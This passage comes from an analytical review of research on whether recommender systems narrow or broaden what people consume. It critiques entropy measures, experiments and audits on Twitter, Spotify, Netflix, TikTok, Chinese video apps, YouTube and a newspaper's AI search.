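|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users, 2014 and 2018 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.47 |
| Invented user, measured entropy | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
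| Invented user, after Miller–Madow correction | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| Invented user, true entropy | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |

More retweeting alone would thus produce about half of the observed rise if real users resembled her. The figure depends heavily on their interests. It would be about 0.35 nats if the main topic took 60 per cent of her retweets, but only 0.03 if she divided them equally between two topics. The Miller–Madow correction barely helps because it relies on the number of topics observed, and after 13 retweets she has covered only about four of her 21 topics.

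Some users also had very few retweets, despite the average of 13. A user with a single retweet has an entropy of zero, whatever their interests. The share of users with few retweets fell over the period, which would have raised average entropy and reduced inequality. The small rise in inequality in 2018 is harder to explain this way, unless retweeting fell that year or became more uneven.

Wang and Chang include the effect of sample size in their equations and present it as a benefit of more sharing. A user's followers do benefit, since someone who passes on 43 tweets is likely to cover more topics than someone who passes on 13. But this is not evidence that the user's own feed or interests became broader.

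Equal-size subsampling would test whether entropy rose only because users retweeted more. Wang and Chang could take the users with at least 13 retweets in every year, draw 13 at random from each user's retweets for each year, calculate entropy, and average over many draws. If average entropy still rose, these users did spread their retweets over more topics. If the rise disappeared, the likely explanation would be that they had retweeted more. The test would leave out the lightest users, who have too little data to say much about.

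In one comparison, Chang and colleagues included only users with at least 21 retweets, so that each user could in principle have covered every topic. But a user with 500 retweets still has far more chances to reach a rare topic than one with 21.

Classification errors also make users' retweets look more varied than they are, and this effect grows with the number of retweets. Chang and colleagues' classifier for the 20 policy topics was 86.4 per cent accurate. Suppose a user retweets only health tweets and the classifier's errors are spread evenly across the other 19 topics. Her true entropy is zero, but her measured entropy would average about 0.46 nats with 13 retweets and 0.61 with 43. Subsampling would remove this growth too, but some false variety would remain.

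### The election and the choice of posts

Even if some of the rise remained after subsampling, the ranked timeline would be only one possible cause. Wang and Chang say they can't separate its effect from that of the 2016 presidential election, which changed both what politicians tweeted about and what their readers cared about.

The election's aftermath could also have changed the topic labels. Chang and colleagues noticed that Democrats in Congress tweeted surprisingly often about law and crime, which they attributed to words such as "criminal" in tweets about Donald Trump and the Russia investigation. A user who had been retweeting about health and then began retweeting about the investigation would seem to have taken up a new policy topic, though she was following a single news story.

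The data also cover only a small part of what people saw on Twitter. Someone who retweeted members of Congress only on defence may have spent the rest of her time reading about gardening, football and physics, none of which counts towards her score. Any non-political tweets by politicians fall into one residual category, which accounts for about 36 per cent of Democrats' tweets and 45 per cent of Republicans' in the longer dataset (2009 to 2019). Wang and Chang accept that low entropy in these data indicates concentrated retweeting of politicians and not necessarily an information cocoon.

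### Where the 50 per cent comes from

Wang and Chang estimate that recommendations' share of exposure rose from zero before 2016 to about 0.50 in 2018. Their data include retweets but not what users were shown, so they inferred this share from the model. They ran it with each year's congressional tweets and looked for the values of r and the retweet rate that best reproduced the changes in average entropy and inequality since 2014.

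The fit is a weak test of the model because it adjusts seven numbers to match only eight figures, two for each year from 2015 to 2018. The seven are the retweet rate in all four years and r in the last three. The fitted retweet rates must stay near the observed ones, but r has no such constraint. If more retweeting, the election or classification errors changed entropy in ways the model does not capture, the fitted r will partly reflect those changes.

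The zero for 2014 and 2015 is an assumption, and Twitter was already recommending tweets by then. In October 2014, The Next Web's *Tweets from accounts you don’t follow will soon appear in your timeline* (2014) reported that a feature adding tweets from accounts the user didn't follow would be permanent. Twitter's *The spirit of experimentation and the evolution of your home timeline* explained that it chose these tweets partly by their popularity and by the activity of accounts the user followed.

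The ranked timeline also worked differently from the model. When Twitter launched it in February 2016, it took the tweets a user was most likely to care about from accounts she already followed and moved them to the top. It was optional at first, and Fortune (2016) reported that Twitter would switch it on for everyone within weeks. This kind of ranking changes which posts from followed accounts a user notices, whereas the model replaces some of those posts with ones matched to her preferences.

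In 2023 Twitter stated that, on average, half the tweets in its For You feed came from followed accounts and half from other accounts. This does not confirm an r of 0.50, because the figure is for a feed five years later and is based on who posted the tweets. In the model, r is the share of the feed whose topics follow the user's estimated preferences. Twitter also ranked tweets from followed accounts by predicted engagement, and it found some of the other tweets through the activity of people the user followed. A feed could therefore take half its tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow and have an r well above or below 0.50.

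The network and the recommendations are also hard to separate over longer periods. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. Recommendations therefore affect which accounts later supply network posts. In the model, users never follow new accounts.

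This uncertainty matters because the fitted value of r for 2018 is close to the threshold at which recommendation stops broadening what users share. In the simulations, that threshold is about 0.52 when users retweet heavily. A slightly higher estimate of r would mean that Twitter's recommendations had narrowed the range of topics people shared.

Twitter was once able to test the effect of ranking directly. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company kept a random 1 per cent of users on chronological feeds when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016. Comparing the two groups' retweet entropy in the same year, with equal-size samples, would rule out the election as an explanation, because both groups lived through it. The comparison would probably underestimate the effect of ranking, because users with chronological feeds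 still saw what users with ranked feeds retweeted.

The company would need to report the comparison both with and without equal-size samples, because ranking may increase retweeting, and equal samples would then hide part of its effect on the variety of tweets users pass on. Twitter said at the launch that people who used the ranked timeline tended to retweet more, though those early users had chosen to switch it on. Huszár and colleagues found that in 2020 ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets for every major party they studied, in some cases to three times their reach in the chronological timeline, which would give users more congressional tweets to retweet.

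## Randomised experiments and counterfactual estimates on streaming, shopping and news services

A company can measure how its recommender affects diversity by giving different recommendations to randomly chosen groups of users over the same period. This rules out elections, seasons and differences in taste as explanations for a gap between the groups. But the result depends on what the comparison group sees, which is often recommendations from another system.

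### Podcast recommendations on Spotify

In 2019 Spotify ran an experiment on people who had never played a podcast in its app. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by David Holtz and five colleagues, reports the results for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries between 18 April and 2 May.

Both groups saw a row of ten podcasts, headed "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each user's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age band and country. Spotify hid the row once a user had streamed or followed any podcast. It fixed both sets of lists before the trial, so the experiment compares the two recommenders without the feedback loop that retraining would create.

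The team measured individual diversity by the entropy of each user's streams across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime.

| | Popularity list | Personalised list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.3% |
| Streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Average category entropy of those who streamed (nats) | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% |
| Difference between users' categories | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
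| Gini across the top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

With personalised lists, people who streamed podcasts listened to a narrower range of categories and differed more from one another in what they streamed, while streams overall were less concentrated on a few podcasts. The first two results match Pariser's picture of separate bubbles, but the third goes against the complaint that recommenders favour hits.

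The direction of the entropy result depends on who is included. Across all users, average entropy rose by 21 per cent, because people who streamed nothing count as zero and the personalised list led more people to stream. Leaving out the non-streamers could bias the comparison, because those who streamed from the personalised list include people who would have ignored the popular one. The team therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed under either list, and found a fall of 11.3 per cent. For this estimate, the team assumed that users of the same age, gender and account age have similarly diverse tastes whether or not they needed a personalised list to start streaming.

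The entropy also depends on how podcasts are labelled. In the popularity group, people who streamed anything had about 1.6 streams each. If every podcast had one category and nobody repeated a category, their average entropy could be no more than ln 1.6, or 0.47 nats. The measured figure is higher because the team splits each stream evenly among all of a podcast's categories, so a single play of a podcast with four categories scores 1.39 nats. Part of the fall could therefore have occurred only because the personalised lists led people to podcasts with fewer labels. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall this explains, but they argue that podcasts with fewer labels probably do cover fewer subjects.

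The measure of difference between users has problems too. It compares each user's category shares with the average user's:

difference = average of (1 − cosine similarity to the average user)²

Someone who plays one category usually resembles the average less than someone who plays several, so the measure tends to rise when individuals play a narrower range of categories. The team does not report the entropy of everyone's streams pooled together, which is a different measure. With 13 categories, the average cosine similarity can't be lower than 1/√13, or 0.28, so the formula can't give more than 0.72. The published 0.753 must come from a slightly different calculation. The comparison between the groups is still informative if the team used the same calculation for both.

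### Beyond the home screen and after the trial

The personalised list had its largest effect on streams from the home screen, where entropy was 17.7 per cent lower than in the popularity group. For streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, entropy was 3.3 per cent lower, and the difference between users hardly changed. The team suggests that recommendations can influence what people look for on their own. But some of these streams may be later episodes of podcasts that users had first found on the home screen.

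The effects shrank quickly once the trial ended, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that a short period of personalisation does not change listening habits for long, so a company can correct its course. Only data from the first few weeks after the trial can test whether habits persisted, because in late May Spotify began showing the personalised row to everyone, which would have made the groups more alike even if the original effect had lasted.

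### Algorithmic and self-chosen music

Anderson and colleagues analysed about 70 billion Spotify plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. For each listener, they calculated one diversity score for songs they chose themselves, such as those from searches and their own playlists, and another for songs Spotify chose, such as those from radio and personalised playlists. Self-chosen listening was more diverse for the vast majority of listeners.

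This gap does not show that the algorithm narrowed anyone's taste. The team points out that people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for music themselves when they want variety. Programmed music also includes charts and playlists compiled by editors, so the comparison isn't purely between personalised and unpersonalised listening.

The team's similarity score also depends on the number of songs. If a listener played n completely unrelated songs equally often, the score would be 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four songs and 0.2 for 25. The kind of listening with fewer songs will therefore look narrower.

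The team also followed listeners from July 2018 to July 2019. Those whose listening became more diverse had shifted from programmed music towards their own playlists and collections. Following the same people is more informative than a single month's comparison, but a growing interest in music could explain both changes.

People who listened more broadly were also more likely to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners were 30 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to leave within a year, while the broadest were only 5 points more likely. If breadth itself keeps people subscribed, a recommender that raises this week's plays by narrowing what people hear could cost the company money later. But the pattern could also arise because keen music fans both listen more broadly and stay longer.

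Anderson and colleagues ran one randomised test, on 540,000 users of Spotify's free service, but it measured plays and skips, not diversity. When users opened a playlist of songs from one decade, Spotify ranked the songs by popularity, by similarity to the user's taste, or with a trained model. Compared with ranking by popularity, ranking by similarity increased plays by 25.7 per cent among users who listened narrowly and by 10 per cent among those who listened broadly. A service that optimised only for plays would therefore gain most by personalising for users who already listened narrowly.

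Better prediction can reduce variety. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) compares two well-known music rankers with two more complex ones, all designed to satisfy listeners. The more complex models satisfied listeners better but recommended less diverse music. The paper considers remedies that include mixing diverse songs into the ranked list and rewarding the model directly for diversity.

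### A shop with the opposite result

In the Spotify trial, personalisation narrowed individual listening and spread streams over more podcasts. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) found almost the reverse in a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer used collaborative filtering, which recommends products by finding patterns in what customers view or buy together. Some users saw recommendations based on what other customers had viewed, some saw recommendations based on what other customers had bought, and a comparison group saw none.

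Across a wide range of product categories, both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales on fewer products, though individual shoppers' purchases could stay as diverse or become more diverse. Lee and Hosanagar's explanation was that recommendations led shoppers to products that were new to them, but led similar shoppers to the same ones.

Niche products gained sales but lost market share. For example, if recommendations raise a niche product's sales from 10 to 12 and a hit's from 100 to 150, the niche product sells 20 per cent more, but its share of their combined sales falls from 9.1 to 7.4 per cent.

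Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this pattern with a model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. A collaborative filter can't easily recommend an item that few people have bought, because it has little information about who else might want it. The experiment gives real-world support for the diversity paradox that Barlacchi and colleagues looked for in simulations.

### Why the two experiments disagree

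The choice of baseline alone could produce the reversal. Suppose an app has four podcasts, A to D, each on a different subject, and four users with different favourites. The table shows what the users might play under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the four users play | Subjects per user | Effective number of podcasts across the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | A; B; C; D | 1 | 4 |
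| Personalised | A and B; B and A; C and A; D and A | 2 | 3.4 |
| Same popular list for everyone | A, B and C each | 3 | 3 |

The personalised system broadens each person's listening and concentrates plays across the app when compared with no recommendations, as the retailer's system did. Both effects reverse when it is compared with the popular list, so each person's listening narrows and plays spread out, as they did with Spotify's system.

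Spotify could have tested this explanation with a long-term comparison group that never saw the row of podcasts, but Holtz and colleagues left those users out of their analysis. Including them would have shown whether the personalised row narrowed listening compared with having no row.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that different measures may also explain the disagreement, because they studied categories while Lee and Hosanagar studied products. This could matter for individual diversity, since someone who buys three brands of coffee instead of one has become more diverse by product but not by category. But it can't explain why the two systems had opposite effects on concentration, because Holtz and colleagues also calculated a Gini index across individual Spotify podcasts, and it fell.

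The algorithms differed too. In the retail experiment, recommendations based on purchases had a stronger effect on concentration than those based on views. Both were compared with the same baseline using the same measure, so the choice of algorithm matters even within one shop. Spotify's network used people's music tastes, which may have let it recommend podcasts that a system relying only on past podcast plays would have missed.

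Holtz and colleagues report that Claussen, Peukert and Sen found in a 2019 news experiment that personalising part of a site made individual readers' choices less diverse, as in Spotify's experiment. The effect also spread to the parts that were not personalised.

### Replacing Netflix's recommender

Researchers can also estimate the effect of a different recommender without switching it on. Zielnicki and colleagues did this for Netflix with a statistical model of what about two million US viewers watched over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, the chance that a viewer picks a title on a given day rises with two quantities:

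appeal = match with the viewer's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it

The size of the bonus depends on the title and its position on the home page. Netflix includes some randomness in its recommendations to learn about viewers, and the team used this randomness to estimate the bonus. The June 2026 version of the paper gives the estimated effects of replacing the current system with three alternatives. The last column shows the effective number of titles, which is the inverse of the Herfindahl index.

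| Replacement | Engagement | Gini across titles | Herfindahl index | Effective number of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% | +3% |
| Same popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% | −30% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% | −27% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that Netflix used about ten years earlier, though the team simulated a basic, untuned version.

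The current system concentrates viewing only slightly more than random recommendations would, and much less than a popularity list would. "Personalised" should not be treated as a single condition, because matrix factorisation, an older method that also personalises, would concentrate viewing nearly as much as showing everyone the same titles. That fits the retail experiment, which also used collaborative filtering.

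People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than average viewers who don't see the recommendation. The model attributes 51.3 per cent of this gap to the targeted viewers' greater existing interest in the title, 6.8 per cent to the boost a recommendation would give with any viewer, and 41.9 per cent to the targeted viewers' stronger response to the recommendation. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most, because they appeal to a sizeable group that Netflix can identify. This helps explain how personalisation can spread viewing beyond the biggest hits.

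To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, showing some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to had a 0.86 correlation with the results, which supports the model's treatment of substitution between titles. But Netflix did not run the three alternative recommenders, so the figures in the table remain estimates.

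The model also gives every viewer the same bonus for a given title and position, although some people probably follow recommendations more than others. The team does not describe retraining the alternative recommenders on the choices they would produce, so the estimates leave out the feedback loop. The diversity measures all cover viewing across Netflix as a whole, so they can't show how narrow each person's viewing is.

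### AI answers in a newspaper's search

In October and November 2024, The Washington Post tested adding AI-written answers to its site search. Readers state what they want when they search, unlike in a feed ranked by engagement, so the result can't show whether engagement optimisation creates filter bubbles. It does show how what researchers count can determine a finding about diversity.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed data on 37,561 readers. One group saw ordinary search results, and the other saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. They sorted the articles into 58 topics, allowing each article to belong partly to several. They then measured the topics readers consumed, both with and without counting the AI answers alongside the articles readers opened.

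| | Ordinary search | AI search, answers and articles | AI search, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Gini across topics, average reader | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.953 |
| Effective number of topics, all readers together | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Gini across topics, all readers together | 0.414 | 0.380 | 0.399 |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

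With answers included, individual readers' consumption became broader and the audience's attention became less concentrated. When the team counted only opened articles, the change for individual readers was too small to distinguish from chance, but the audience as a whole still spread its reading over slightly more topics.

How the team counts answers explains part of the difference. They average the topics of the articles an answer cites and count the answer as one item. An answer citing five articles, each on a different topic, would count as five effective topics, while each article alone would count as one. A reader therefore looks broader after seeing one such answer than after opening one article, even if she reads only the answer's first sentence.

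Other reasonable choices in the analysis changed the size of the effect considerably. In the main analysis, the gain was about one effective topic per reader. It fell to 0.32 when the team refitted the topic model from a different random starting point, and rose to 4.22 when the team classified the text of the answers instead of the cited articles. Diversity increased in every case, but the estimate of one extra topic is not very reliable.

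Larger samples per reader did not cause the individual gain. When the team drew two items at random from each reader, the AI search group still had about one effective topic more. But the individual comparison covers only readers with at least two items. Because answers count as items, 61 per cent of the AI search group qualified, compared with 30 per cent of the other group. As in the Spotify trial, the change being tested also affected which readers were compared.

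Readers' consumption broadened and also became more alike. The average reader consumed 69 per cent more material on the most widely read topics, and AI search answers accounted for 98 per cent of that increase. Sunstein wanted media to give people both unexpected subjects and common experiences, and by this measure AI search supplied more of each. It is less certain that readers absorbed any of this material, because the team counted an answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen. But readers spent 58 per cent more time on search pages, so many probably read at least part of the answers.

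Random assignment was also less certain than in a standard experiment. The newspaper did not disclose its assignment code, and the share of readers who got AI search varied from day to day. The two groups differed slightly before their first search. The results were similar after adjusting for these differences and for the week readers joined.

### Letting readers adjust a news feed

If personalisation can narrow a feed against a reader's wishes, giving readers control over the ranking might broaden it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 102 US voters who used a purpose-built political news recommender in late 2021. Each person rated 30 articles in a session of about an hour, and the recommender retrained after every rating. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others could also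 see what the system had inferred about their interests and political views, and adjust those inferences with sliders.

Unlike the Spotify and Netflix studies, this one measured what the recommender would show, using the 200 articles it ranked highest for each person. The study measured diversity of viewpoints rather than topics, using the entropy (scaled from 0 to 1) of five political positions from very liberal to very conservative.

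Diversity fell by 0.16 without the sliders and by 0.17 with them, so giving users control did not prevent narrowing overall. Many people used the sliders to move from partisan articles towards the political centre. This made their recommendations less extreme but also less diverse, because centrist articles replaced a wider mixture.

Liu and colleagues also divided participants into three groups by how diverse their recommendations were at the start. In the middle group, diversity fell less with the sliders (by 0.12) than without them (by 0.27). In the group with the most diverse initial recommendations, it fell more with the sliders (by 0.37) than without them (by 0.24). Each of these groups had only 34 people, split between the two versions of the system, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

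The sliders did make people more aware of how little variety they were getting. But everyone in the study had a personalised feed, so the experiment can't show how much of the narrowing came from personalisation. The first recommendations were based on a questionnaire, and some of the narrowing may have happened because the system replaced those rough guesses with what people wanted to read.

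## Short-video and social-media feeds: audits, usage logs and experiments

Video apps and social networks constantly run experiments on their own feeds but, as Pappalardo and colleagues note, restrict outsiders' access to the results. Most independent researchers therefore create automated accounts, analyse records of past viewing, or pay people to change their settings.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers script each account's behaviour, so the user's taste can't explain why two accounts receive different feeds. An audit can show what a platform does in response to a given behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. Usage logs cover real people, sometimes hundreds of thousands. But if everyone in the log had the same recommender, researchers can't tell how broad their viewing would have been without it.

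Randomised experiments on feeds can measure effects on real people, but participants influence one another. A person with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through a ranked feed. An experiment can therefore estimate the effect of switching one person's feed, which may differ from the effect of switching everyone's.

### Scripted interests on TikTok

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through US internet connections. In September 2025, 64 of them used the For You feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days. The researchers gave each of these accounts a stance on one disputed subject (flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and an interest in cooking, which served as a neutral topic.

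To establish an interest, an account searched for the subject and watched 25 matching videos. The language model GPT-4.1 then classified each video on the For You feed using its description and audio transcript. If the video was about cooking, or matched the account's subject and stance, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped all other videos after a second or two.

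Half of these accounts started by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on their disputed subject. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70 per cent of their feeds, but almost all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the disputed subject after three days made little difference.

The other 32 accounts started with only the disputed subject, but they still liked any cooking videos TikTok showed them. The paper's appendix gives these totals for each subject.

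| Subject | Videos shown | On the subject | Cooking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 7,677 | 3,010 (39%) | 714 (9%) | 3,953 (51%) |
| Flat earth | 9,969 | 472 (4.7%) | 2,675 (27%) | 6,822 (68%) |
| Vaccines | 10,003 | 121 (1.2%) | 510 (5%) | 9,372 (94%) |
| Climate change | 5,099 | 3 (0.1%) | 1,202 (24%) | 3,894 (76%) |

The main text gives higher counts than the appendix, including 735 videos for flat earth and 5,117 for US politics, without explaining the difference. The appendix may count each video only once, however many accounts saw it. The order of the four subjects is the same in both sets of counts.

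The feeds changed at different speeds. For the politics accounts, matching videos increased rapidly after the first day and reached 60 to 80 per cent of the feed. They fell to about 20 per cent towards the end of the third and sixth days, which the team interprets as TikTok exploring other interests. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. The vaccine accounts saw mostly unrelated videos until near the end, when cooking videos made up more than half of the feed.

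Pecher and colleagues describe the shift towards cooking as a neutralising effect. Their script helped to produce it through the preference loop, because the accounts engaged with every cooking video that appeared and TikTok responded by showing more. A flat-earth believer with no interest in cooking would have skipped those videos, and we can't tell from the audit what TikTok would have offered instead.

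The supply of videos also matters, but it can't explain the whole pattern. TikTok's video counts for each subject's ten most common relevant hashtags added up to about 178 million for cooking, 31 million for US politics, 22 million for vaccines, 1.2 million for climate change and 0.6 million for flat earth. Flat earth had less than a thirtieth of the vaccine total but took up about four times as large a share of its accounts' feeds. TikTok may deliberately hold back some subjects. While preparing the audit, the team found that the site blocked some searches, often about climate change.

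Some of the 121 vaccine videos may not have been about vaccines. In tests on 350 videos, GPT-4.1 identified the subject correctly 95 to 98 per cent of the time, but all its mistakes were false positives, which inflate a count proportionally more when the true number is small.

The audit also doesn't measure topical breadth. If cooking fills 80 per cent of a feed, the feed has 1.6 effective topics when one other topic fills the rest, and 3.0 when 20 topics share the rest equally. The team didn't run an account without interests for comparison, whereas Kaplan and colleagues did in their own TikTok audit.

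TikTok accounts that had watched only right-leaning or only left-leaning political videos continued to receive mostly the same side, with no drift to the left or right. In January 2026 Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts that liked both sides equally. Left-leaning videos made up about 85 per cent of these accounts' political videos at the start and 90 per cent after nine days. The researchers caution that current events may explain this lean. They also cite an audit from the 2024 presidential race in which TikTok favoured Republican content, so neither lean is necessarily permanent.

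### Imitating two real viewers

Few people like and bookmark every video on their favourite subject. Two volunteers whom Zhao and colleagues recorded watching 1,719 videos liked 6.5 per cent of them. The team used the recordings and an automated interview to train a model to imitate each volunteer, then had the models watch videos through new Bilibili accounts.

After 800 videos, the number of different categories in each run of 50 videos had fallen by 20 per cent for the first persona and 40 per cent for the second. Category entropy declined similarly, though the paper gives no figures. Counting categories in runs of equal length avoids the usual problem that people who watch more seem to have broader tastes.

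The decline is hard to interpret without a comparison account that skipped videos at random. A platform that has no data on a new user has reason to show a broad sample, so almost any learning will narrow the feed. Zhao and colleagues attribute the second persona's steeper decline to that volunteer's more polarised viewing habits, but two people are too few to test this.

The model also imitated the second volunteer poorly. Its predictions of watch time were off by 19 seconds on average, while the volunteer's average watch time was only 22 seconds. A general-purpose language model did at least as well without training.

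The table gives the team's escape scores for three platforms. A score of 0 means no change after a persona reversed its viewing habits, and 1 means a complete change.

| Platform | First persona | Second persona |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |

For the first persona on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of the feed, and musical performance, previously outside the top ten categories, became the largest. The feed responded, though several old categories remained. Douyin's score of 0.11 is close to what random variation could produce in samples of this size, so its feed may hardly have changed for the second persona.

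### A year of viewing on Chinese apps

Logs can show whether narrowing continues beyond the first few hundred videos. Li, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform*, followed 569,975 people from the day they joined Kuaishou, 1 January 2021, to the end of that year. Kuaishou, which employed three of the researchers, supplied records of both the videos it showed people and the videos they watched.

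Diversity rose for about two months and then fell, most clearly in the number of categories people saw. Entropy fell less, and it stayed level among the most active users. The team did not compare equal numbers of videos from each week, so lighter use later in the year could explain some of the decline.

Because everyone joined on the same day, the log also can't separate the effect of account age from that of the time of year. For example, the early rise coincided with the Lunar New Year holiday. Comparing people who joined in different months would show whether diversity peaks after two months of use or in late winter.

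People watched a narrower range of videos than Kuaishou showed them, which Li and colleagues attribute to personal choice. Watched videos are a subset of those shown, so they can't cover more categories. But their entropy was also lower, and entropy can rise in a subset. This suggests that users' choices added to any narrowing the recommender had caused.

The team then tested whether better personalisation goes with narrower viewing. They measured personalisation by the share of recommended videos that a user watched, and found almost no correlation with diversity (−0.05). But they normalised each user's entropy by the number of categories that user had watched, not the number available, so a feed split equally between just two categories gets a perfect score. This makes the result weak evidence that personalisation is harmless.

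Users who followed a wider range of creators also watched a wider range of videos, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation disappeared for creators users found outside the recommended feeds, for example through search. Li and colleagues conclude that the recommender missed some of users' interests. But users can follow creators from the feed only if the feed shows them, so some of the original correlation was inevitable.

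In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) looked for narrowing within broad interests, as when a sports fan's feed shrinks to football and then to one team. They used a year of records from 400,000 new users of a leading Chinese video app. The app sorted videos into 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and 512 narrower still.

Towards the end of the year, users saw fewer broad categories. An increase at the middle level partly offset this decline, and the finest level changed little. A typical user might have stopped seeing films and music but seen more kinds of video game. If users had simply watched less, all three counts would probably have fallen, so this pattern is better evidence of a real change in what people saw than a fall in a single count would be.

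The paper's main finding, that the share of users in a bubble stayed roughly constant, is much less informative. It relies on the same below-the-median test as *SimTok*. That test can't detect narrowing that affects everyone, because the share can change only when the number of users tied with the median changes.

This also undermines the team's comparison of likes, shares and comments with plain watching, because that comparison uses the same test. When they counted only videos that people had watched without reacting, the share of users in a bubble fell over most of the year. They conclude that the recommender may rely too heavily on explicit signals such as likes.

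The most widely reported figure comes from Piao, Liu and colleagues (2023), who studied a video service and Microsoft News. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*, entropy had fallen for more than 57 per cent of active users after a year. Random drift would have lowered it for about half of them, so the figure suggests a modest tendency towards narrowing. It does not measure how far anyone's entropy fell.

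Piao and colleagues also built a model of how cocoons form. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* explains that matching people with similar content and learning from positive reactions push the model towards a cocoon, while negative reactions and random exploration push it away from one.

These logs describe older versions of the apps. In November 2024, China's internet regulator gave companies three months to fix algorithms that create information cocoons (Fortune, 2024). Platforms including Douyin, Kuaishou and Bilibili changed their recommendation features in response, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. Comparable logs from before and after would show whether the changes broadened anyone's feed.

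### Do recommendations lead to popular videos?

*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) audited YouTube to examine the other complaint, that recommendations favour hits. The audit started from videos about the South China Sea territorial dispute. For ordinary videos, its software collected the top five recommendations beside each one, then the top five beside each of those, and so on. For Shorts, YouTube's short videos, it scrolled through 50 in a row, waiting 3, 15 or 60 seconds on each. The software stayed logged out and began each chain with an empty browsing history.

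Views, likes and comments rose along the chains, gradually for ordinary videos and much more abruptly for Shorts. With the 60-second wait, engagement dipped at every fifth video because YouTube inserted advertisements.

Some rise was almost inevitable, because videos about maritime law have small audiences and most routes away from them lead to something more popular. A suitable baseline would be to pick a view at random from the whole site and see which video it went to. In a crawl of YouTube described in *Web Video in Numbers* (2017), the median video had 3,161 views, but more than a quarter of all views went to the top 0.1 per cent of videos. Picking a view at random would therefore often pick a very popular video, without any recommender. Dagtas and colleagues had no such baseline, so their audit can't show that YouTube favours popular videos more than viewers already do.

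They also write that Shorts recommendations became less diverse, but they measured engagement, emotion and toxicity, not the range of topics. They did not calculate whether different recommendation chains ended at the same popular videos. Such overlap would be more direct evidence of concentration.

### How unevenly views are spread

Estimates of view inequality depend on how researchers find the videos. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared tools for collecting TikTok data and found that Apify, a commercial scraper, returned videos with more views than TikTok's own research interface did. A tool that misses unwatched videos will overstate how many views a typical video gets and can understate view inequality.

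*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) avoids this problem. The researchers requested every possible identification number for a slice of time instead of searching for videos, which finds a video whether or not anyone has watched it. Earlier estimates mostly come from less complete collections.

| Source | Videos | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| *Web Video in Numbers* | YouTube, from a crawl | Top 0.1%: 27% |
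| *#TulsaFlop* (2020) | TikTok, including many about one political protest | Top 1%: 76% |
| *Shorter Is Different* (2024) | Kuaishou, with at least one view | Top 0.1%: 59% |

*#TulsaFlop* studied how TikTok users spread a plan to disrupt a Trump rally in Tulsa. *Shorter Is Different* compared Kuaishou with Bilibili and found Gini coefficients for views of 0.977 and 0.959. Views would be equally concentrated if 2.3 per cent of videos on Kuaishou and 4.1 per cent on Bilibili shared all the views equally and the rest had none. But the paper's counts imply about 270 million videos on Kuaishou and fewer than 5 million on Bilibili, and the apps also differ in video length, audience and much else, so ranking is only one possible reason for the gap.

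Users can watch largely different videos even when views are concentrated on a small share of them. *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver videos faster, collected about six months of viewing history from each of 100 TikTok users. They watched an average of 332 videos each per day, or about 6 million in total, of which 3.9 million were different videos. The average video therefore appeared in fewer than two of the 100 histories. The most popular videos appeared in far more, but most of the 3.9 million appeared in only one.

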